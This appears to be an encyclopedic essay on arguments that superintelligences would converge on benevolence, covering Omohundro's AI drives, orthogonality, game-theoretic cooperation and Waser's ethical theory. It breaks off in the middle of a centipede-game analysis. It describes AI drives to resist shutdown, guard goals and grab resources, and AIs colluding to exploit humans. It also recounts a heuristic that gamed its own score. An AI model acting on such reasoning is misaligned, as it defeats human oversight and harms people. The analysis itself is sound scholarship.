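# Arguments that rational superintelligences would converge on cooperation and benevolence

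## What was claimed, and the game theory behind it

Between about 2008 and 2013, several artificial intelligence researchers and transhumanist writers argued that a superintelligence would treat humans well because it would have good reason to. A superintelligence is an artificial agent far better than any human at reaching its goals in nearly all fields. Benevolence here means treating humans well, for whatever reason. The arguments rest on the gains from cooperation, enlightened self-interest, or reason itself. They differ from the claim that a superintelligence would discover moral facts and act on them.

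People made two versions of the claim. In the strong version, any sufficiently intelligent agent will treat humans well, whatever goals its builders gave it. In the weaker version, intelligence makes good treatment more likely but does not guarantee it, so there is still a risk to manage. Someone who believes the strong version has little reason to work on making AI safe, and may come to see that work as harmful. For example, *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a later forum post, calls the attempt to control superintelligence the greatest existential risk.

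Lincoln Cannon, a blogger in the transhumanist movement (which favours using technology to extend human abilities), leaned towards the weaker view in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010). He doubted that a superintelligence without benevolence could last. He wrote that a machine bent on winning at chess, making money or curing cancer might destroy the conditions that make its goal possible, and he questioned whether a machine that defeats itself counts as superintelligent. He also expected a lasting superintelligence to be flexible enough to respond to the evolutionary pressures that he thought had pushed humans towards benevolence. The argument about self-defeating goals is weaker than it seems, because an agent that wants to make money has a reason to keep an economy running but not to keep everybody in it comfortable, and chess needs no humans at all. Cannon did not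 rely much on this argument, and he agreed completely that engineers should build benevolence in and not wait for it to appear.

A few overlapping groups debated the argument. Researchers working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, held their first conference in Memphis in March 2008. Mark Waser, who argued that ethics is a stable outcome for intelligent agents, presented *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008) at an AI symposium that November. Transhumanist bloggers such as Cannon also took up the question. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation in San Francisco, took the other side. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that the Institute aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion",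 in which machines that can make themselves smarter quickly surpass humans. The Institute's remedy was Friendly AI, its name for an AI deliberately designed to be safe for humans and good to them.

Some people who doubted the Singularity Institute's case did not believe that a superintelligence would automatically be benevolent. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel reconstructed the Institute's argument that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly architecture would probably improve itself very fast, and would then probably have a mind that fits badly with human values, as most possible minds do. He thought the line of argument made sense but rejected its premises, which doesn't require believing that intelligence brings kindness.

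### The basic AI drives and the orthogonality thesis

The optimists had to answer, above all, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper from the Memphis conference. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in the accompanying talk, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

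A robot whose goal is to play chess gains from improving its own software, since a better algorithm helps in every later game. It also gains from having consistent preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ever ending up better off by its own standards, and other agents can exploit the same flaw to take its money. The robot has reason to guard its goals, because a future version with different goals might not play chess. It also has reason to stop anyone switching it off, because it can't play while off, and to gather space, time, energy and matter, because these help with nearly any goal. The goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in gathering them.

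Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, distinguished final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants only as a means. In these terms, Omohundro's drives are instrumental goals that serve a very wide range of final goals. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He compared these goals to filing a tax return, which serves many people's quite different ends, though nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

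In the same paper Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go together with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allowed for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also took no stand on whether an agent with bizarre goals, such as counting grains of sand, would be *rational* in some richer sense, though it could still be formidable. The idea existed before Bostrom named it. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, credits him with formalising it, and Muehlhauser and Helm cite writers from 2000 onwards in support of the warning that a vastly powerful AI could be disastrous if its goals differ from ours. That warning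 makes sense only if great intelligence does not bring the right goals with it.

The thesis is only that superintelligences with alien goals are possible, which is consistent with the weaker version of the optimists' claim, that such superintelligences would be rare. But if some superintelligences would not care about humans for their own sake, the strong version can be true only if even those agents have some other reason to treat humans well.

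### Final and instrumental benevolence

An agent has final benevolence if it wants humans to do well for their own sake, and instrumental benevolence if treating them well serves some other goal. Joshua Fox made this distinction in a talk that Cannon reports, using "axiomatic" instead of "final", and attributed the instrumental kind to other parties' ability to monitor, punish and reward. Fox and Carl Shulman considered three ways intelligence might lead an agent to treat humans well in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010): because doing so benefits the agent, because the agent has a lasting benevolent disposition, or because it values human welfare for its own sake. They argued that these routes are either insufficient or unlikely to arise in a highly intelligent AI without deliberate design.

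The two kinds of cooperation can look identical from outside for years. Hofstadter (1983) gives an everyday example in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*. A driver can't check whether the mechanics at his usual garage changed the oil, but they have a reason to be honest because they want him to come back. If his radiator fails near Gillette, Wyoming, on a cross-country drive, the garage there will never see him again. If that garage does honest work, the explanation must be something other than his future business.

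An agent can also turn an instrumental motive into a final goal. Bostrom points out that an agent might miss good deals if partners cannot trust it, so it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let partners verify the change. This would be a credible commitment, a promise or threat that others can see the agent will carry out. Omohundro credits Shulman with a hostile version, in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and reveals this desire to deter rivals. Both strategies require that others can inspect the agent's goals and that their trust or fear is useful to the agent.

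Much of the optimists' case concerns benevolence as a means to other goals. Waser, as summarised by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), holds that intelligent agents converge on cooperation and trade as instrumental goals, just as they do on self-protection and resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to find out which of these goals an agent pursues when they conflict. In the model, an agent acts in each region of a universe, limited by the resources it holds, and picks the plan whose final state has the highest total value across all regions. Extra resources can only widen its choice of plans. So even if the agent assigns no value to what happens in one region, such as the one where humans live, it loses nothing by carrying out any scheme there that yields at least as many resources as it uses, and it may gain a good deal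 elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent will trade and cooperate only as long as this gains it more than taking resources by force.

They concede that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The model represents humans only by how their region responds to each of the agent's actions. The outcome therefore depends on how much humans can offer the agent and how much they can make it lose by using force, and the model leaves both open. The optimists expected cooperation to be advantageous largely because of game theory.

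### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of cooperation between self-interested agents is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation discovered in 1950. Hofstadter tells it as a secret trade. Two people who will never deal with each other again agree to swap goods by leaving bags in a forest. Each has to choose between leaving a full bag (cooperating) and leaving an empty one (defecting). The usual scoring is this, with your points first in each cell:

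| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is better either way, so two self-interested players will both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

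The argument only requires each player to know his own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) observes, so it does not depend on what the players think of each other. On this standard analysis, superior intelligence does not help players escape the dilemma, and a brighter player is, if anything, less likely to overlook the case for defecting. If dealings between humans and a superintelligence resembled a single round of this game, the theory would count against the optimists.

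### When the game repeats

The players' incentives change when they expect to meet again. In a strategy game theorists call GRIM, a player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. John Nash described it in comments on a 1950 experiment in which Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds and found that they did not always defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash noted that GRIM is an equilibrium when the game repeats indefinitely, which means that neither player gains by switching strategies while the other keeps to GRIM.

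This holds only if the players care enough about the future. Let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much the next round counts relative to the present one. It can stand for impatience or for the chance that a next round will take place, and the arithmetic is the same. Against a GRIM player, cooperating for ever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Defecting at once brings 5 points now and 1 point in every later round:

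5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiply both by (1 − δ), and cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, that is, when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The 2 in the numerator is what a player gains in the round he cheats. The 4 in the denominator is that gain plus the 2 points he loses in each later round. With δ at 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and cheating 14. With δ at 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4. A selfish player would also carry out the threat, because once both sides expect defection, defecting brings 1 point and cooperating brings 0.

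This makes cooperation a rational outcome for patient egoists. It does not make it the only one. Against somebody who defects every time, the best reply is to defect every time, however patient you are. The result also depends on conditions that are easy to forget:

- The game must have no last round that the players can see coming. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, give the reason: if both players know the number of rounds, both will defect in the last one, so neither has anything to protect in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Reasoning of this kind, from the end of a game to its beginning, is backward induction. Hofstadter's version has a buyer who learns, after years of honest exchange, that the dealer will probably die within a month or two. An egoist would start leaving empty bags.
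- The players must recognise each other and remember what happened. Someone who can cheat unnoticed, or come back under another name, escapes the penalty.
- The victim must be able to punish. The whole calculation runs on the drop from 3 points to 1.
- The players must have similar power. Both face the same table here, so a breakdown costs each of them the same, and neither has a move that removes the other from the game. If the stronger player loses little when the weaker one stops cooperating, the future has to count for more before cooperation pays.

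### Axelrod's tournaments

The optimists' best-known evidence that niceness works came from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. In 1979 he invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the repeated game against one another. Hofstadter recounts that fourteen entries arrived, and Axelrod added a program that chose its moves at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. The aim was to collect the most points in total, not to beat any particular partner. Anatol Rapoport's TIT FOR TAT, the shortest entry, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

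Programs that tried to be cleverer tended to hurt their own scores. One called JOSS played much like TIT FOR TAT but defected without provocation about a tenth of the time. TIT FOR TAT answered the first such defection by defecting, the two then took turns defecting, and after another unprovoked defection they both defected for the rest of the match. Axelrod sent a full analysis to everyone who wanted to enter a second tournament. That tournament drew 62 entries, some from people hoping to exploit the forgiving programs they now expected to meet, and TIT FOR TAT won again. Only one of the top fifteen programs was ever the first to defect, compared with fourteen of the bottom fifteen.

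Axelrod then simulated the second tournament over many generations, giving each program a share of the population in proportion to its previous score. HARRINGTON, the only exploitative program among the top fifteen, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weak players. The weak players then died out, and HARRINGTON had died out too by the thousandth generation. Axelrod writes on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that he also showed mathematically how a small cluster of reciprocators can establish cooperation among egoists and then resist invasion.

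The tournaments did not show that intelligence leads to cooperation, though it is easy to see why they appeal to anyone hoping that a selfish superintelligence would learn to behave. TIT FOR TAT beat programs many times its length, and it needs only to recognise its partner and remember one move, which Hofstadter notes even bacteria can do. No player had an advantage in strength either. Axelrod described the setting as "an environment of mutual power", and his rules guaranteed this, since even at its most numerous HARRINGTON had the same two moves and the same table of payoffs as the programs it exploited.

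## Mark Waser: ethics as a stable outcome for intelligent agents

Mark Waser based an ethical theory for machines on the idea that agents benefit from cooperating with those they will meet again. He presented the first version in Arlington, Virginia, at a symposium on biologically inspired cognitive architectures (overall designs for artificial minds). In the abstract he called intelligent machines a risk to human freedom and existence, and wrote that people would have to teach them how to be nice to humans and why. He proposed a universal foundation for ethics, which he described as an attractor in the state space of intelligent behaviour, meaning a region of all the possible ways to behave towards which intelligent agents tend to move. He thought human moral codes conflict because each has evolved only part of the way and people have generalised it wrongly, not because ethics lacks a simple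 foundation, as many people conclude.

Omohundro had warned that AIs without explicit goals to the contrary would probably behave like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources. Waser recalled in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014) that he had offered humans as the counterexample. He argued that an intelligence with enough foresight is "guaranteed" to realise that ignoring other people works only for a short time before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". This is the strong version of the optimists' claim, at least for agents with that foresight.

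### The argument step by step

Waser set out the reasoning most compactly in *Waser’s 3 Goals of Morality*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI risk. He wrote it as an agent's train of thought. With the points about foresight and attractors added, it runs as follows:

1. An agent wants whatever it wants.
2. It depends on other agents, because their help brings its goals closer and their interference sets them back.
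3. The others have goals too. The members of a community get furthest with everyone's goals if they behave ethically and improve the community.
4. A rational community therefore punishes members who do not, even if the punishment is only to withhold help.
5. An agent that foresees this will behave ethically and improve the community, because that is the best way to get help, avoid interference and reach its own goals.
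6. This holds for almost any goals, so communities of intelligent agents settle into ethical conduct and return to it after disturbances.

Waser's argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because it presents ethical conduct only as a means to whatever the agent wants. It resembles the repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that a whole community, rather than a single partner, stops cooperating with an agent that defects.

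The weakest premise is that the agent depends on others. Waser wrote that the agent recognises its "obligatorily gregarious nature", which describes humans well. People need others to feed them as infants and to supply nearly everything they use as adults. A machine that can make its own parts, run its own power plants and copy itself may need nobody's help, and then it has to care about others only if they can interfere with it.

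The members of a community also do not always do what is good for it. Someone who refuses to trade with a thief loses the benefits of that trade, so each honest member would prefer that the others refuse. This makes punishing wrongdoers itself a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Human communities often manage to punish them, through courts and gossip among other means, but rational members will not necessarily do so.

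Even if the community does punish, the agent has a reason to do whatever the community rewards, whether or not it is good. If a community rewards the persecution of outsiders, a self-interested member should join in. To show that self-interest leads to ethical conduct and not just obedience, Waser needs the premise that rational communities reward ethical conduct because it serves everyone's goals. But that premise covers only the goals that the community takes into account.

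### What an attractor is

In the week after the symposium, Goertzel (2008) discussed Waser's argument in a blog post, *Ethics as an Attractor*. He read it as claiming that a society without some form of ethical, cooperative behaviour is unlikely to survive unless it adopts one, and that a new society that grows gradually is likely to evolve its own. Goertzel noted that ethics being an attractor would mean only that a society with the right characteristics that *almost* has ethics will eventually get it. There may be other attractors with very different properties, and Waser would need a stronger argument to show that every such society must end up ethical.

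A small calculation with the earlier table of payoffs illustrates this. Suppose a large population contains only two types, reciprocators who play TIT FOR TAT and defectors who never cooperate. They meet at random and play the repeated game with a discount factor of 0.9. The player on the left earns:

| | Against a reciprocator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 30 | 9 |
| Defector | 14 | 10 |

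If a share *p* of the population are reciprocators, a reciprocator earns 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 9 + 21*p* on average, and a defector earns 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 4*p*. Reciprocators therefore do better when 17*p* is greater than 1, that is, when they make up more than about 6% of the population. If the more successful type spreads, the population moves towards one of two attractors, all reciprocators if it starts above that share or all defectors if it starts below it.

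The model favors Waser's argument when agents give the future a lot of weight, since reciprocity then spreads if just over 6% of the society starts out as reciprocators. With a discount factor of 0.6, the required share rises to 50%. At 0.5 or below, reciprocity is no longer an attractor in this model, because defectors gain on reciprocators at any mixture of the two. So even among patient agents, the outcome depends on how many reciprocators the society starts with.

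Later writers have made the claim sound more certain than this. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a forum post, presents cooperation as the state on which complex adaptive systems converge and defection as a pathological exception, but in the calculation above, a population of defectors is stable. The post's prediction is about superintelligences descended from large language models, AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text, which it says have the deep structure of human values. If that is right, their benevolence would come from their origins, and the argument would not extend to intelligent agents in general. The post also grants that the orthogonality thesis remains logically possible.

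### Goertzel's objection about unequal abilities

Goertzel found no precise definition of ethics in Waser's paper, so he supplied one. He began with a code of social behaviour, by which he meant the rules, habits or principles that guide how an agent treats others in its society. The code is an ethics if it meets four conditions:

- The agent is flexible enough to adopt it or not, without immediate disaster either way.
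- The agent can reason about how social situations would have gone if things had been different.
- The code leads the agent to do things that it thinks it would not otherwise do.
- The agent believes that these things benefit others.

Goertzel gives his own example from when he was five, when his little sister asked for one of the toys he was enjoying most. After a moment's thought, he gave it to her. He then told his great-uncle that it sometimes feels good to do something for someone else that you don't want to do.

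By this definition, a machine that behaves well only because it fears retaliation has no ethics. It would behave the same way without its code, since its calculations would still favour good behaviour. Waser's steps explain why a calculating agent might behave well when its calculations favour doing so, but not why it would keep to its code when they favour breaking it, which is the case that worries people about superintelligence.

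Goertzel suggested that humans may acquire much of these codes as unconscious habits that are hard to reason about, because adults teach children ethics mostly by example, reward and correction. People then deliberate consciously about their own interests, while their habits serve society. This works partly because people can't easily inspect and rewrite their habits. An AI that can edit its own code might not have that limitation.

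His main objection, though, was about power. He said that oppression among humans is arguably unstable because an underclass will eventually revolt, which it can do because healthy adults have roughly the same intrinsic abilities, whatever their place in society. He asked readers to imagine a scenario like H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, in which a smarter, saner and stronger group takes control. The rulers kill any sufficiently able member of the underclass or take them into their own ranks, and they kill or demote the less able among themselves. After some generations, the two classes really would differ in ability. Members of each class would then be under pressure to treat one another ethically, but under no such pressure toward the other class.

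Goertzel thought this unlikely to happen among humans, who all share one basic design. AIs need not share a design or have similar amounts of computing power. In a society with two groups of radically different ability, he suggested, the attractor might be ethical behaviour within each group and exploitation of the weaker group by the stronger. He excluded humans' power over animals and parents' power over children from the comparison. Animals don't meet his conditions for ethical agents, and children grow up, so parents have reason to be kind to the people who will later make decisions about their care. He was left with a narrower form of Waser's claim, that ethics may be an attractor among agents of roughly equal ability.

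Waser replied in the comments that slavery was a counterexample. An overclass had exploited an underclass, and in his view slavery ended because it is less economically viable than ethical cooperation, especially in the long run, and not because the slaves revolted. He wrote that much of his hope for the future rested on the idea that oppressing others is economically unwise when people can work out fairer arrangements. Goertzel answered that slavery was not quite the case he had in mind, because the slave class never had drastically lower intrinsic abilities, whatever racists have thought.

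Goertzel's answer rebuts Waser's example but not his underlying point. If fair treatment is more profitable than oppression, an overclass might treat people fairly even if they couldn't revolt. Enslaved people could do everything that free people do, and people who gain from their own work have more reason to do it well, so an overclass has something to gain by freeing them. A superintelligence would gain in the same way only if humans could still do something for it that it couldn't do more efficiently by other means. The history of slavery doesn't show whether they could, since both sides were human.

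### From argument to design

In a second symposium paper in 2009, Waser derived an ethical system from one "Kantian imperative", a command for every rational agent whatever it wants. In *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines*, Waser (2010) then proposed a hierarchy of motives. At the top is an unchanging "super-goal" that is optimal for everybody, including the machines. At the bottom are reflex-like sensations, emotions, effects on attention and other biases that enforce it. He wanted the lower levels to keep behaviour roughly correct even when the machine is immature, uncertain, malfunctioning or sabotaged.

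The phrase "optimal for all" is imprecise. Economists often call an arrangement optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. An arrangement in which one machine owns everything meets that standard, provided the machine has some use for all of it. To exclude such cases, the super-goal needs a rule for weighing one party's interests against another's.

Waser gave such a rule in *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's three laws for fictional robots. An agent should not be selfish, should not be short-sighted or "over-optimize", and should maximise progress towards all conscious and willed goals. It should give equal weight to the number and diversity of those goals, and to its own goals and those of others.

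He argued that these goals follow from a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI should work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, so far as their wishes would then agree. Waser contended that this volition converges on the reasoning in his numbered argument. He claimed that an AI with the three goals in a suitable goal architecture would be a Friendly AI.

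However, self-interest and the third goal lead to different behaviour. If a community punishes theft but not stinginess, a self-interested agent will stop stealing but remain stingy. An agent with the third goal will give away its surplus whenever doing so would advance someone else's goals more than its own. Self-interest may give an agent reason to behave well enough to satisfy its neighbours, but not to count their goals as equal to its own. The designer has to add that equal weighting as a further moral principle.

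LessWrong readers mostly objected to the wording. One found the goals too confused for a human to follow, let alone program into an AI. The same reader couldn't see what avoiding over-optimisation might mean, other than failing to improve things that ought to be improved. The reader also doubted that short-sightedness would be an AI's problem, since some of the ways an AI might destroy humanity arise when it takes too long a view.

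Waser answered that, in his experience, simulations run within normal ranges until some values suddenly shoot off to extremes because the programmer left out a minor detail, such as a rule against a nearly impossible case. He also mentioned people who pursue money at the expense of their happiness. A reader replied that such people are optimising the wrong thing, not that they are too good at earning money. The reader argued that an AI told not to over-optimise would waste some of its money to avoid having too much, rather than pursue happiness instead.

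After some argument, Waser accepted a reader's rewording, that one should not over-optimise one aspect at the expense of overall utility. Another reader pointed out that an AI with a single top-level goal doesn't need this warning, because pursuing that goal already settles the trade-offs between its parts. This is right if the top-level goal is right. But Waser's simulations suggest that the designers may have left something out of that goal, in which case pursuing it harder makes things worse. This is a serious worry, and the second of his three goals does little to address it, since the AI can't tell when to stop from a faulty measure of overall utility.

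The most useful objection was to the word "selfish". It is usually clear what selfishness is in humans, because they have self-centred goals by default and balance them against others, but an AI has no such default. The reader asked whether an AI is selfish if it makes its creator happy at the expense of other humans, its creator's friends happy at the expense of humanity, or humanity happy at the expense of other animals. Somebody has to decide whose interests count before a command not to be selfish can settle these cases.

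Waser also wrote in the post that evolution and history show that cooperation and ethics are stable attractors, while submitting to slavery is not, at least for those who don't have to submit. Readers in the thread did not respond to the claim about attractors. The claim about slavery seems to assume that the machine has interests of its own that serving humans would frustrate. A machine whose final goal is to serve humans would have nothing to rebel for, so Waser's claim gives no reason to think its service would be unstable.

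### Whether machines would have to learn ethics

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Pitt read the 2008 paper as an argument that Friendly AI is "essentially inevitable". They noted that Waser linked greater intelligence with greater cooperation and drew on evolution, human history and economics for support. They contrasted him with Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who thought a vastly superhuman mind was extremely unlikely to care about human benefit. Goertzel and Pitt took neither side, as they thought no method could guarantee a Friendly AI but developers could improve the odds.

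Their reading is hard to reconcile with the abstract of the 2008 paper, in which Waser insisted on precautions and on teaching machines to be nice, since nobody would have to teach good behaviour if it were inevitable. The two fit together if Waser meant that intelligent agents become ethical in the end, but that people must make machines ethical before they do serious damage. He wrote something close to this in 2014, when he held that sociability would *eventually* become a stronger drive than sociopathy. But he reasoned that since so many people disagreed with him, a machine could also fail to see this, and that an insufficiently evolved one with badly designed motives "could easily be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem".

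On this reading, Waser believed the strong version of the optimists' claim about the long run and something like the weaker version about the years that matter most to people now alive. However, a society can return to an attractor after a disturbance only if its members survive the disturbance. If a machine wiped out humanity during its sociopathic phase and then treated other machines well, Waser's prediction would come true without benefiting humans.

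In the 2014 paper, Waser also gave reason a smaller role. He wrote that humans are held in check by "not our rationality but our “moral sense”". He cited the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who asked why most people restrain their appetites most of the time, even where social constraints do not apply. Waser answered that evolution has in effect done an enormous computation showing that morality is good for us, while "rationality" often leads to the opposite conclusion. If so, humans are a poor example of how foresight affects an agent, because they may leave their neighbours' property alone out of guilt and shame without ever considering retaliation.

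He therefore wanted a machine to have well-designed emotions that can overrule its calculations, and that it can't modify any more than humans can modify theirs. As a warning, he retold a story from Douglas Lenat's 1983 report on Eurisko, a program that invented heuristics, or rules of thumb, and scored their worth. One heuristic quickly reached nearly the highest possible score. Lenat's team eventually found that whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the heuristics had full access to the program's code, they could also have altered any safeguard written in it. The team ended up protecting a small part of the code from all changes.

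Such protection might not hold against a superintelligence. Waser reported that Yudkowsky thought sealing off the goal system was not viable in the long term. Yudkowsky relied instead on making Friendliness the machine's only top-level goal, so that it would always want what is best for humans. Waser objected, as he had in 2011, that this works only if nobody can interfere from outside, the goal contains no contradictions and nothing can displace it by accident or malice. Both objections have force. Omohundro's argument about goal preservation suggests that a machine would defend moral emotions if they were part of its final goals. If they only obstruct its goals, it has a reason to look for ways around them, which a superintelligence would be good at finding.

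By this stage Waser saw attractors as a danger as well as a source of hope. Yudkowsky had argued that the range of possible minds is so large that nobody can reliably predict what a nonhuman intelligence will want. Waser doubted that the range of *stable* minds is anywhere near as large. He cared about how many attractors lie near a given design and might pull it into unsafe territory. He recommended making machines fairly humanlike, because people know that region of possible minds best. Goertzel and Pitt preferred explicit goals to humanlike motives. They wrote that a human who could outwit everyone else might discard ethics in favour of personal wants, and that people with great power and no oversight often abuse that power.

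### Whether the community includes humans

The argument protects humans only if they belong to the community whose help and punishment matter to the machine. Waser refers to "the community" in the steps of his argument but doesn't say how to determine who belongs to it. There are two obvious ways to define membership.

One way to decide who belongs is to count those who can help or hinder the agent. This fits the appeal to self-interest, but humans then belong only as long as they have something to offer or can do harm. Fox and Shulman raised this difficulty when they asked about an AI too powerful for humans to threaten. Waser answered that many diverse agents do better than a single immense one, even if nobody can threaten it. That would give the AI a reason to coexist with other agents, though not necessarily with humans.

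The other way is to count everyone who has conscious and willed goals as a member, as his third goal does. Humans then belong, however little power they have. In 2014 Waser insisted that morality should not distinguish between minds by what they are made of, and he criticised Yudkowsky for always putting human needs before those of machines. But this is a moral principle, and a machine that doesn't already hold it has no reason to treat powerless humans as members.

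Waser accepted that humans might lose out under his principle. If there were eventually a thousand machine minds for every human, each with its own goals, and only numbers counted, human goals would have about a thousandth of the weight. But Waser gave the diversity of goals as much importance as their number, which would help humans to the extent that their goals are unusual. He thought it selfish and immoral to expect an AI to save humanity no matter how many other civilisations it had to sacrifice. He also thought it dangerous, because others might single humans out for expecting this.

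Powerful machines could also protect humans by policing one another. Imagine ten equally powerful AIs, each of which deals in every round with the nine others and with a group of humans who have no means of retaliating. Each dealing uses the earlier payoffs, except that an AI can take 5 points from the humans in every round instead of the 3 it gets by treating them fairly. An AI then earns, per round:

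| Situation | From the humans | From the nine AIs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI treats humans fairly | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| The AIs exploit humans and cooperate with one another | 5 | 27 | 32 |
| One AI has exploited humans, and the others no longer cooperate with it | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Suppose the AIs agree to permanently stop cooperating with any AI that exploits humans. An AI that breaks this rule might as well cheat its nine peers in the same round, since it will lose their cooperation anyway. It earns 50 points in that round instead of 30, and 14 instead of 30 in every later round. Obeying the rule is at least as good as breaking it if 20 ≤ 16δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 5/9. So reasonably patient AIs could deter one another from exploiting people who have no power.

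The AIs could equally well agree to exploit humans and deal honestly with one another, which is Goertzel's society of two classes. Each AI would then earn 32 points per round instead of 30, and one that began to treat humans fairly would lose 2 points each time. This arrangement is stable if δ is at least 1/2, so it requires slightly less patience than the humane one. Since every AI earns more under it, AIs acting only from self-interest will choose it over the humane arrangement. An AI that expects to meet something stronger than itself might prefer a rule that protects the weak, but its reason would be fear of the stronger party.

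Waser's 2014 design would prevent some of the inequality that Goertzel had worried about. Waser thought that single entities of peerless power, efficiency, size and speed do a community far more harm than good, and gave huge corporations and captured governments as present-day examples. He therefore proposed an unbreakable emotional rule that "no self will want to be without peer". The rule would make Goertzel's condition of roughly equal ability part of the design. Engineers would have to install it before any machine became powerful enough to do without equals. A machine whose only peers were other machines would also satisfy the rule, so humans would still depend on whether those machines cared about them.

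## Waser's centipede puzzle: whether rationality recommends trust

Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma breaks down when both players know which round will be the last. In a two-part LessWrong post in December 2012, Waser asked how a rational player should play the centipede game, which also has a known end. His wider theory depends on agents with foresight finding trust worthwhile, but on the standard analysis of this game, such agents would not trust each other.

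### The game and its standard solution

Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in 1981. In the version Waser used, there are two piles of money, one of $4 and one of $1, and two players take turns. A player can stop, taking the larger pile and leaving the smaller one to the other player, or pass, which doubles both piles and gives the other player the next turn. The game lasts at most six moves.

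| Move | Who decides | First player gets if play stops here | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Second player | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | First player | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Second player | $8 | $32 |
| 5 | First player | $64 | $16 |
| 6 | Second player | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | | $256 | $64 |

Backward induction starts at move 6, where the second player can take $128 or pass and get $64, so she takes the $128. The first player foresees this at move 5. He can take $64 or pass and get $32, so he takes the $64. At move 4 the second player prefers $32 to $16, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier move back to move 1, where the first player takes $4. The players leave with $5 between them, although they could have shared $320.

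This argument depends on what the players believe about each other. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, showed that the first player stops at once if the players have common knowledge, at the start, that both will choose rationally at every point that play actually reaches. Common knowledge means that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) casts doubt on whether such a belief would last. If the first player passes, he has done something that, by the argument, no rational player does. The second player may then doubt that he is rational, or that he thinks she is, which weakens the case for stopping at move 2.

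It doesn't take much doubt to change the answer. At any move before the last, suppose a player can stop and take *x* dollars. If he passes and the other player stops next, he gets half of *x*. If the other player passes as well, he can get 4*x*. With *q* as the chance that the other player passes, passing pays better when

(1 − *q*)*x*/2 + 4*xq* > *x*, that is, when *q* > 1/7.

So a purely selfish player should pass whenever he sees more than about a 14% chance that the other will do the same.

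### The game show

In Waser's variant, the other player has a reason for that doubt. A game-show contestant writes down her strategy in advance. The host reads it and must then play to maximise his own winnings. She plays two games, moving second in one and first in the other.

Take the game in which she moves second. If she writes that she will stop at move 6, the host stops at move 5 and she gets $16. If she writes that she will pass at move 6, the host passes all the way, collects $256 and leaves her $64. She can do better than either by leaving the last move to chance. Suppose she writes that she will pass at moves 2 and 4, and at move 6 will pass with probability *p*. At move 5 the host compares the $64 in front of him with what he can expect from passing, and he stays in the game if

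32(1 − *p*) + 256*p* > 64, that is, if *p* > 1/7.

She wants *p* to be as low as possible, because each pass at move 6 costs her $64. A probability of 1/6 is just high enough to make the host pass at move 5, and she can produce it by rolling a die. He then expects $69.33 from passing, and she expects $128 × 5/6 + $64 × 1/6, or $117.33.

When she moves first, the same method works one move earlier. She has to keep the host from taking $32 at move 4, so she writes that she will pass at move 5 with probability *p*. He expects 16(1 − *p*) + 128*p* from playing on, which again exceeds $32 when *p* is above 1/7. If she sets *p* at 1/6, she expects $58.67.

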